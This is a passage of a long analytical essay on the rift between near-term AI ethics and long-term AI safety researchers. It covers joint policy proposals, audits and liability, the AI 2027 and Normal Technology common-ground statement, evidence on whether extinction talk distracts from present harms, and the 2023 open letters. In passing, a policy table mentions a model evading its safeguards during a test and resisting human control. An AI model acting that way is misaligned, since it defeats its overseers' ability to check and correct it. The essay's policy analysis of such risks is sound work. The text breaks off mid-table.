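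The episode closely resembles the AI case, since Ng and Bostrom also disagreed about whether a speculative technology deserved attention. It suggests that a public quarrel can distort a debate, but we can't tell from it which policies a united field would have won. A policy agreement might not have helped, because journalists could still have reported the scientific dispute.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 did better. They were worried about recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms, and they set shared standards for research. According to work that Stix and Maas cite, their open discussion stimulated public interest and gave policymakers a firmer basis for their own debates. This is reasonable evidence that researchers can make their field more credible by addressing its risks together. However, the biologists could apply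 the standards in their own laboratories, while near-term and long-term AI researchers mostly want to constrain companies that they don't run.

The best support for the premise comes from the 1950s and 1960s, when technical and social scientists worked together to oppose anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They continued to agree closely on concrete policy goals, explained these goals to the public in ethical terms, and built links with US policymakers and Soviet scientists. They won over key figures in the administration, and Stix and Maas credit them with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such missiles.

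These scientists influenced a treaty, but they also shared a new theory of nuclear deterrence, which they had developed and were spreading to policymakers. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what people can achieve when they agree on a policy for conflicting reasons. Their contacts in government may also have mattered as much as their unity.

One divided field and two united ones are too few to establish the premise. Stix and Maas don't look for united communities that failed or divided ones that succeeded, and they claim only that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's difficulties.

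Stix and Maas briefly mention a closer precedent, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Countries with very different philosophies endorsed it without settling why people have rights. But the declaration consists mostly of general principles, so governments could accept it and still disagree about what it required of them. They warn AI researchers against agreements that stop at general principles.

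### Where the communities might cooperate

Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for joint policy work:

- **Publishing research.** Researchers could adopt more cautious norms about releasing work that others might misuse. Near-term worries include crime, misinformation and the abuse of vulnerable people, while the long-term worry is the open development of advanced AI.
- **Military AI.** Activists, lawyers and groups such as the Future of Life Institute had already worked together for years on global regulation.
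- **Public debate.** Both communities have reason to oppose AI-enabled disinformation, because a society needs reliable information to deal with any of its problems.
- **Political autonomy.** Limits on technology that shapes what people see and want would address present surveillance and manipulation. They would also reduce the risk of "value lock-in", in which one generation or party imposes its values on the whole future.

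They also want the communities to study together which measures work, for instance whether publicly naming a biased product leads the company to correct it, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. This modest suggestion is one of their best, because both communities would benefit from finding out that a measure fails, and they could run the study without first agreeing on a policy.

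The near-term community could obstruct its own work by supporting the proposal on publishing. Both communities might want a company to think carefully before it releases a powerful model. But if the company responds by keeping the model secret, outside researchers can no longer examine it for bias.

This is an example of what Stix and Maas mean by calling such agreements "brittle". If the two sides haven't discussed their reasons for an agreement, they don't know which new development will cause one of them to withdraw. Stix and Maas therefore regard such agreements as a stopgap and think the deeper debate should continue. They do not want the communities to merge, and accept that some projects will interest only one of them.

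Stix and Maas describe a worst case in which the communities agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Such an agreement would discourage further argument about principles without requiring anything specific of developers. Stix and Maas instead recommend concrete measures, such as a certification scheme that specifies its safety tests.

They also expect a policy to last longer if it does not assume further advances in AI but would still work if those advances came. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report on policy for Europe, similarly identifies twenty options that perform well in all five futures it considers, including a consolidated AI market, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. Such a list is helpful to people who disagree about what will happen, but less so if they disagree about what it means for a policy to perform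 well.

### Five policy levers

Specifying the tests in a certification scheme means choosing which dangers to test for, and at that point the communities' different reasons become relevant again. The same is true of most policy levers, the instruments through which governments can influence AI development. For five common ones, the two communities' aims and the resulting choices might look like this:

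| Lever | What the near-term community wants | What the long-term community wants | Where the wording forces a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Evidence of errors and discrimination in systems already in use | Tests for dangerous capabilities and for resistance to human control, ideally before release | Which harms an audit must cover, and whether auditors examine the model itself or its use in a court or hospital |
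| Incident reporting | A record of harm to people, including small harms that add up | Early warning of near misses, such as a model evading its safeguards during a test | Whether an event counts if it hurt nobody, and whether a pattern of minor errors counts |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection for staff who reveal discrimination, privacy breaches or exploitation | Protection for staff who reveal that a company has ignored signs of catastrophic risk | Whether the company must have broken a law, and whether contractors qualify |
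| Liability | Compensation for victims, without an impossible burden of proof | A strong reason for companies to be careful before a disaster | Whether victims must prove fault, whether the developer or the user pays, and whether creating a risk is enough |
| Transparency duties | Disclosure of training data, known errors and where a system is in use | Disclosure of the capabilities and safety plans of the most advanced models | Which developers a threshold catches, and whether the public or only the government sees the information |

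Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest of these policies for the two communities to share. A law can cover several kinds of wrongdoing, and protecting an engineer who reports a dangerous model doesn't weaken the protection of a colleague who reports a biased one. The communities compete more over audits, because auditors have limited time and testing for dangerous capabilities requires different skills from testing for bias. An expert in extracting dangerous knowledge from a model may know nothing about how a court uses risk scores.

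Thresholds cause a similar problem. A transparency law that applies only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power would cover the few companies that build the most advanced systems but miss a small firm that sells sentencing software. If the law applied to any system that courts, hospitals or lenders use, it would cover the small firm but might miss a powerful model that a laboratory has not yet released. Legislators could include both tests, but the law would then regulate many more companies, and more of them would have a reason to oppose it.

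Liability divides the communities more deeply because they want it to achieve different things. A person who was wrongly imprisoned can sue afterwards, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Long-term researchers therefore have reason to want penalties for taking a serious risk, even when it causes no injury. In March 2026, a coalition of left-wing, right-wing and religious groups called for criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Both communities could support that wording, but it applies only after the harm has happened.

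### A joint statement by two rival groups

The most direct test so far involved two groups with very different expectations about AI, both of which published widely read work in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) listed eleven points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*.

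The statement, which the magazine Asterisk published on its blog, grew partly out of a workshop in July 2025. Participants from both sides spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

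Five of the eleven points are forecasts. The group expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, and to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. By strong AGI they meant systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within a decade, but would probably not come before 2029. They also thought AI would soon match human experts on most existing tests, but might still be unreliable at errands such as booking a flight.

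The other six points concern policy:

- Researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations, so society also needs other safeguards.
- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should evaluate their systems, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
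- Governments should build up enough technical expertise to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, so governments should watch for it and information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

The statement therefore supports four of the five levers in the table and omits liability, though it gives little detail on any of the four.

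Most of this fits Sunstein's description, although the statement doesn't mention him or Stix and Maas. While the statement was still being prepared, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that common ground on policy mattered more than agreement in beliefs. They doubted that anyone could find a sensible midpoint between the two forecasts, because each depends on a different account of how technology affects society, and combining them might produce an inconsistent view. They also warned that even "relatively 'easy'" measures would be a huge challenge in practice.

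The group did not resolve its main disagreement. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and become far more capable than Kapoor and Narayanan think possible. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that better technical design can't remove external obstacles, such as the need for real-world data. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

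This disagreement makes some of the shared policies less secure than they look. The heading says that AIs "must not" control critical systems, but the text below it refers to current AIs. A note adds that the *AI 2027* side may favour handing over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a job for people. The agreement could therefore end when a company claims to have met the standard. The group did write this difference down, which is a good remedy for the brittleness that worried Stix and Maas.

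The group also said it was working on measurements that would show which forecast was coming true. Six months later, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) published *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, on a closely related subject. Its 18 authors include Narayanan but none of the *AI 2027* signatories, so the paper does not show that the collaboration continued.

### Who took part

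Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen can speak for much of the long-term community, or at least for those who expect superintelligence soon. Kapoor and Narayanan are less typical of the near-term community. Their earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*, dealt with the present and near-term effects of AI, but in their guide they announced a move to "the medium-term future of AI". None of the signatories is known mainly for work on discrimination, labour or surveillance.

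This affected what they agreed on. The statement doesn't mention discrimination or privacy, but calls for transparency from "frontier" developers and for audits of AI systems during and at the end of training. The transparency duty probably wouldn't cover a company selling sentencing software, and an audit that ended with training wouldn't show how judges used the software's scores. In both cases the wording is closer to what the long-term community wants. This is a little surprising, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

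The joint statement is good evidence that people can disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive and still support many of the same policies. It is much weaker evidence that Crawford and the people she criticised could also agree on policies. Testing that would require a researcher on biased sentencing and a researcher on human extinction to write one audit rule together, including the list of harms it covers.

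## Whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms

Crawford argued in 2016 that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, and other critics of the long-term community have repeated the claim since. A researcher who studies biased sentencing, for example, might refuse to help write a joint audit rule if she thinks it would publicize talk of extinction and take attention away from wrongly jailed defendants. If she is right, bridging the two communities does harm, because every joint letter that mentions catastrophe draws attention away from people already being harmed. Otherwise, she risks little more than her time by helping.

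### What the claim requires

Concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms only if it uses a limited resource that would otherwise have gone to those harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argued in 2023 that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people copy one another in deciding where to direct it. This supports the idea that attention is limited, but doesn't show that present harms lose out. A newspaper that makes room for a story about extinction may drop one about interest rates rather than one about AI's present harms. The essay also warned that concern about extinction would distract people from problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics.

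Critics have made the claim about several resources, and it could be true of one and false of another:

| Resource | What is limited | What distraction would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | How much a person can worry about | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job losses |
| Press coverage | Space and reporters' time | Editors run fewer stories on present harms than they otherwise would |
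| Legislators' time | Hearings, staff and votes | A discrimination bill stalls while a committee works on catastrophe |
| Research funding | Grant budgets | A funder cuts its fairness programme to pay for work on extinction |
| Talent and advice | Careers and seats on panels | A fairness researcher changes subject, or a government invites someone else |

Counting is not enough to settle whether concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 stories a month about biased algorithms and none about extinction, and a year later publishes 15 a month about bias and 20 about extinction. Bias now makes up only 43 percent of these stories, but readers see more about it than before. Concern about extinction would still have distracted from bias if the paper would have run 25 stories about bias had nobody mentioned extinction.

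Concern about one danger could also increase concern about another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues this but acknowledges that one worry sometimes crowds out another.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern directly. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

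Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

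The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The P value in brackets is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

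| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the May result for impact supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June study did not reproduce it. The June estimate and its uncorrected P value of 0.45 imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with at most a small fall. However, the June study included only Americans, so it did not repeat the British half of the May study. It also had participants rate every statement, whereas those in May rated one of each kind.

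The bigger weakness is that participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas the distraction claim is about having to choose between them. The first two studies also asked for rankings, which do force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. The answers about impact are also hard to interpret, because participants thought existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate harms, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction.

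Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for a year. But the experiments are good evidence for the cautious conclusion Hoes gave in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, stories about extinction are unlikely to distract people from those subjects.

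Critics can reply that they were mainly concerned with institutions, not with how worried newspaper readers are. A minister could remain just as worried about discrimination but spend time discussing superintelligence instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but says they leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

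### Press coverage

Journalists have written much more about present harms than about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and found 16,312, from outlets in 27 countries, that reported a negative effect of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for discrimination and bias, 13.6 percent for privacy and about 25 percent for economic risks.

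These figures are approximate. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the effects into categories, and its choices often differed from those of two people who had sorted a sample by hand. So the researchers kept only the six broad categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases the people had identified. Some economic risks were also speculative, such as financial systems too complicated for anyone to control.

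Existential risk clearly didn't dominate the coverage, but it might still have displaced other topics. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning outlets did (in 9.1 percent of articles versus 6.8 percent) and environmental harms less often (0.7 percent versus 2.4 percent). The outlets' politics are a more likely explanation for this pattern than displacement, since right-leaning editors may have had little interest in AI's environmental harms anyway.

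A better test would track coverage over time, especially through the spring of 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Google searches are a rough substitute for coverage. After that spring, searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation higher than they had been since ChatGPT's launch, and those for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher. Searches for autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation.

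Growing interest in AI as a whole could have hidden some displacement. In an estimate that allows for this growth, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches about existential risk went with a 0.3 rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and a 0.3 fall in searches about copyright. Most of the other estimated effects were close to zero. Other influences could have affected both kinds of search, so this is weak evidence against the claim. The data end in 2023.

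### The argument in premises

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* contains the most careful analysis of the distraction argument. Its seven authors include Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote the 2020 critique of the labels "near-term" and "long-term", and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

They reconstruct the argument from articles in the popular press, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". (*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, replies to the same editorial.) Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

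- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on possible future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

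They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent, but they already had power and resources, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. As evidence that companies have to deal with immediate problems, the paper cites Google, which withdrew Gemini's image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

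They doubt the effect on politicians because California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several about deepfakes and other fake content. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because legislators had already spent time on the bill he vetoed. One of his objections was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which is close to what near-term critics say.

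The paper concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but allows that some distraction is possible. For example, a government worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while some accounts of existential risk imply that this would achieve little. The paper is right that critics have seldom shown cause and effect, but a lack of evidence that talk of extinction causes distraction does not show that it causes none. A critic could also set aside all four effects and argue that committees have limited time, so hours spent on one subject are unavailable for others. The paper does not examine how committees divide their time.

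### Legislators' time

At the November 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those governments actually deal with them. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

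The best-documented case in the United States suggests that industry's arguments distracted from present harms more than concern about extinction did. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, and found that present harms received too little attention, mainly for this reason. Industry witnesses promised enormous benefits, described AI's development as inevitable and warned against losing America's lead, and senators repeated these ideas. Concern about catastrophe had not produced much action on catastrophe either. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but still dismissed a pause as something that wouldn't happen.

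Leach was looking for ideas that served the industry, and she did not measure how much time anyone spent on each subject. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, both present concerns. Her study still raises the possibility, awkward for critics, that promises of a cure for cancer, rather than warnings of catastrophe, push discrimination off the agenda. If so, silencing the long-term community would not put discrimination back on the agenda.

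The number of AI laws that states pass is not fixed. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 99 enacted in 2024 and 136 in 2025. CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, also found that states had passed more technology laws than the year before. Many state AI laws deal with child exploitation, deepfakes, privacy and government use of AI, according to Built In, a technology news site. But legislators' capacity does have limits. As the number of AI bills introduced rose from 635 to 1,136, the share that became law fell from about 16 to 12 percent, by MultiState's counts.

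The content of those laws gives critics more evidence. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) describes a move from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules based on transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* contrasts the variety of 2025 bills with 2024, when laws such as the Colorado AI Act concentrated on automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. New York's RAISE Act instead covers the most advanced models. Critics would expect this sequence, but business lobbying against the cost of broad frameworks would produce it too.

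The claim may now be most plausible in Congress. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two federal proposals for outside assessment of AI. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have a government centre license organisations to assess the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo such assessments every six months. Either could create an auditing system like the one the near-term community wants, but for different harms. Legislators might later extend it to discrimination, or they might feel they had dealt with AI and move on.

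Researchers could test this version with the collection used in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), where more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents are each scored from 1 to 3 on how extensively they cover 24 kinds of risk. They could check whether coverage of discrimination fell as proposals about catastrophe increased, and compare it with coverage of other subjects that legislators were handling at the time. The test would miss bills that were never written for lack of time.

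### Money, careers and seats on panels

The evidence on funding comes from a few grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the risk of extinction from AI had become front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

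*Examining popular arguments* cites continued funding of this kind as evidence against distraction. These grants make a collapse in funding look unlikely, at least in 2023. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the publicity. The amounts also don't cover universities and government agencies, and they don't show how much the foundations would have given if extinction had stayed out of the news. The claim that concern about catastrophe diverts funding from present harms therefore remains largely untested. A good test would need figures up to 2026 from funders that support both kinds of work.

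The claim that concern about catastrophe draws talent away from present harms is also untested. The near-term community loses a colleague when a fairness researcher takes up AI safety, but not when a physicist does. Researchers could distinguish these cases by tracing people's careers. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson described are consistent with the claim, but companies also cut staff for ordinary financial reasons.

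Invitations to advise are the clearest case of a fixed resource. When the Senate subcommittee discussed principles for regulation, its three witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom have warned about catastrophic risks. None specialised in discrimination or labour. Leach's list of witnesses does not show who would have come instead. It might have been another executive, since many of the other witnesses worked in the technology industry. The subcommittee's records of whom it considered and turned down would be better evidence than its final list.

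## How the proposals were received

At first, only a few writers cited or recommended the bridging proposals, usually in passing. In 2023 two open letters about advanced AI started a much more public quarrel, and several prominent near-term researchers explained why they did not want to work with the people behind the letters. Many of their objections also apply to the bridging proposals, though they were not replying to Baum or the other bridging authors.

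### Citations and recommendations

As of May 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 28 works citing Baum's 2018 paper. That is three or four a year, a modest number for a proposal to regroup a field.

The publisher's page for *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* lists five works that cite it, all from 2023 or 2024. Judging by their titles, three deal with near-term subjects: the costs of AI hype, public attitudes to military AI, and responsible AI systems. A fourth, on why businesses adopt AI, belongs to neither community. The fifth is Sætra and Danaher's attempt to settle the dispute. It is mildly encouraging that work on near-term subjects cites a comment co-written by the director of an existential risk centre. But five titles are a tiny sample, and the study of business adoption may cite the two-page comment only to note that a debate exists.

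People closer to the long-term community used the proposals to argue that the two sides had no real quarrel. On an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about advanced AI, one commenter answered a question about the two sets of concerns by recommending Baum's 2018 paper, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's, and Stix and Maas's. The commenter said there shouldn't be much conflict, since everyone was working towards safe and beneficial AI. Near-term researchers who disagreed were unlikely to be reading the forum.

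Christopher Eldred welcomed Baum's paper in a 2017 blog post, *We Don't Need Superintelligence for AI to be Transformational*, but he wanted someone to study what the AI of 2017 would do to society over 30 years as it became cheaper and easier to use. He had seen nothing like this in the literature. Like Ng, he thought politicians could do nothing useful about superintelligence yet. He also found most near-term work short-sighted, because it dealt with gig workers and biased algorithms but not with deep changes to government or social life. He asked, for example, how children who grow up talking to a voice assistant such as Alexa would differ as adults. Parson and colleagues described a similar gap two years later, and Prunkl and Whittlestone made it their own research area. Eldred is only one reader, but he wanted medium-term research before anyone had proposed it as a bridge between the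 two communities.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute showed the clearest interest of any ethics organisation, publishing a summary of Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper. The summary called the divide artificial and agreed that it kept researchers from noticing relevant work by the other group. Yet it also credited the paper with a "helpful distinction" between near-term issues, which are well understood and arise from recent progress, and long-term issues, which may arise far in the future from much more advanced AI. Those definitions mix certainty, dates and capabilities, which Prunkl and Whittlestone had written their paper to discourage. In 2021 the institute also published Stix and Maas's summary of their own paper, *Bridging the Gap* (2021).

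### An offer from one side

The main proposals came largely from institutes that study catastrophic risk. Baum directed one such institute, ÓhÉigeartaigh directed another, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which has a broader remit. Stix was a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, but CSER lists *Bridging the gap* among its papers. None of them worked at an organisation such as the AI Now Institute.

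This means that people from one community, or close to it, decided what to offer the other, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a later appeal for cooperation, reports that some near-term researchers would work together only if the long-term community acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. The earlier proposals had concentrated on shared subjects and policies. If more near-term researchers had helped to write them, this condition might have come up before 2023.

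### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asks whether people should automate all jobs and build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

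The letter had some features that could have helped bridge the two communities. Besides the pause, it called for systems to mark synthetic media and track their origin, and for audits and liability for harm. It also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known near-term paper that warns about large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, criticized the letter in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also said that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter put forward priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor.

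On 31 March Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* published a reply through her institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with the letter that synthetic media should be marked, as they had recommended in 2021, and that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI development. But they thought the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points. They listed three harms that the letter did not address: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

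In their reply, the researchers made their own demands, that companies disclose their training data and model architectures and that the law hold builders responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had used, and moderators traumatised by filtering a system's output. They wrote that AI development was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", because companies were choosing its direction for profit.

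This exchange shows a difficulty that Stix and Maas had underestimated. The *Stochastic Parrots* researchers thought the other side's reasons were harmful in themselves. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust ChatGPT uncritically and to blame the software for what its builders do. Someone who believes this can support rules on synthetic media and still refuse to sign a letter that justifies them with a story about machines replacing humanity. Both sides might have accepted a text that listed only the measures, but the pause letter opened with its reasons.

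### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

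Such a short statement is easy to sign because it leaves out timelines, causes and remedies. It is close to the vague agreement that Stix and Maas had warned against. People in the long-term community and industry united behind it, but it gave near-term researchers no reason to join because it included none of their concerns, except perhaps under "other societal-scale risks".

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day, accused the signatories of inconsistency. It argued that the executives among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the signatories thought the danger was more distant, it questioned why they considered it as urgent as a continuing pandemic, a war that made nuclear conflict more likely,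 or climate change.

Researchers can reasonably answer that someone who expects the danger in 15 years, and thinks it will take 15 years to prepare, has an urgent task even without believing that the next model will be lethal. The executives are harder to defend. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, concedes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the heads of the leading laboratories paid "at least lip service" to safety by signing, and then raced ahead.

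### Nature's editorial and a reply from Cambridge

Other near-term researchers wanted the discussion to move away from long-term risks. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings in May 2023 by urging people to notice when science fiction is "dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems.

In June the journal *Nature* took up this position in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. It asked the organisers of Britain's forthcoming AI summit to invite researchers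 who study AI's harms and representatives of communities at particular risk. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted this request in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) and complained that the editorial had dismissed the risk without engaging with it.

The long-term community could have shared the first complaint, since Stix and Maas had also worried about arms-race thinking. But *Nature*'s editors thought warnings about extinction were helping to cause that thinking.

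The fullest reply came from two people connected with the institutes behind the proposals. Huw Price had been academic director of both Cambridge centres, and Matthew Connelly was then director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) cited Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's comment and called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also gave examples of how the two kinds of risk are connected, such as that if addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, society will cope less well with every other threat.

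Price and Connelly's main argument is that the worse a possible outcome is, the more certain people should be before they ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is much worse than an unnecessary test. Price and Connelly compare AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in freezing weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

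Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation as a very crude standard for judging the risk from AI that might threaten the whole species. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. They argue that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly know that the risk from AI was low enough to ignore.

This is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but the aviation figure is hard to use. AI development has no equivalent of a flight, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to each new model, each year or the whole history of the technology. The argument also depends on a false alarm doing fairly little harm. Price and Connelly do not answer *Nature*'s complaint that the alarm itself encourages an arms race and weakens regulation. If that complaint is right, a false alarm does serious harm, and even a true one might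 make the disaster more likely.

Their *Challenger* story, about experts whose managers didn't want to hear from them, also fits near-term researchers quite well. *Don't slip into binary thinking* notes that some people lost their jobs for raising concerns about algorithmic harm, often at companies that later invested heavily in alignment work.

In October 2023 *Nature* published a letter from Price and Connelly titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. Other safety researchers also tried to show that they cared about both long-term risks and present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop discussing present harms.

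### Where the demands coincided

The four texts asked for different kinds of things:

| Text | What it asked for |
|---|---|
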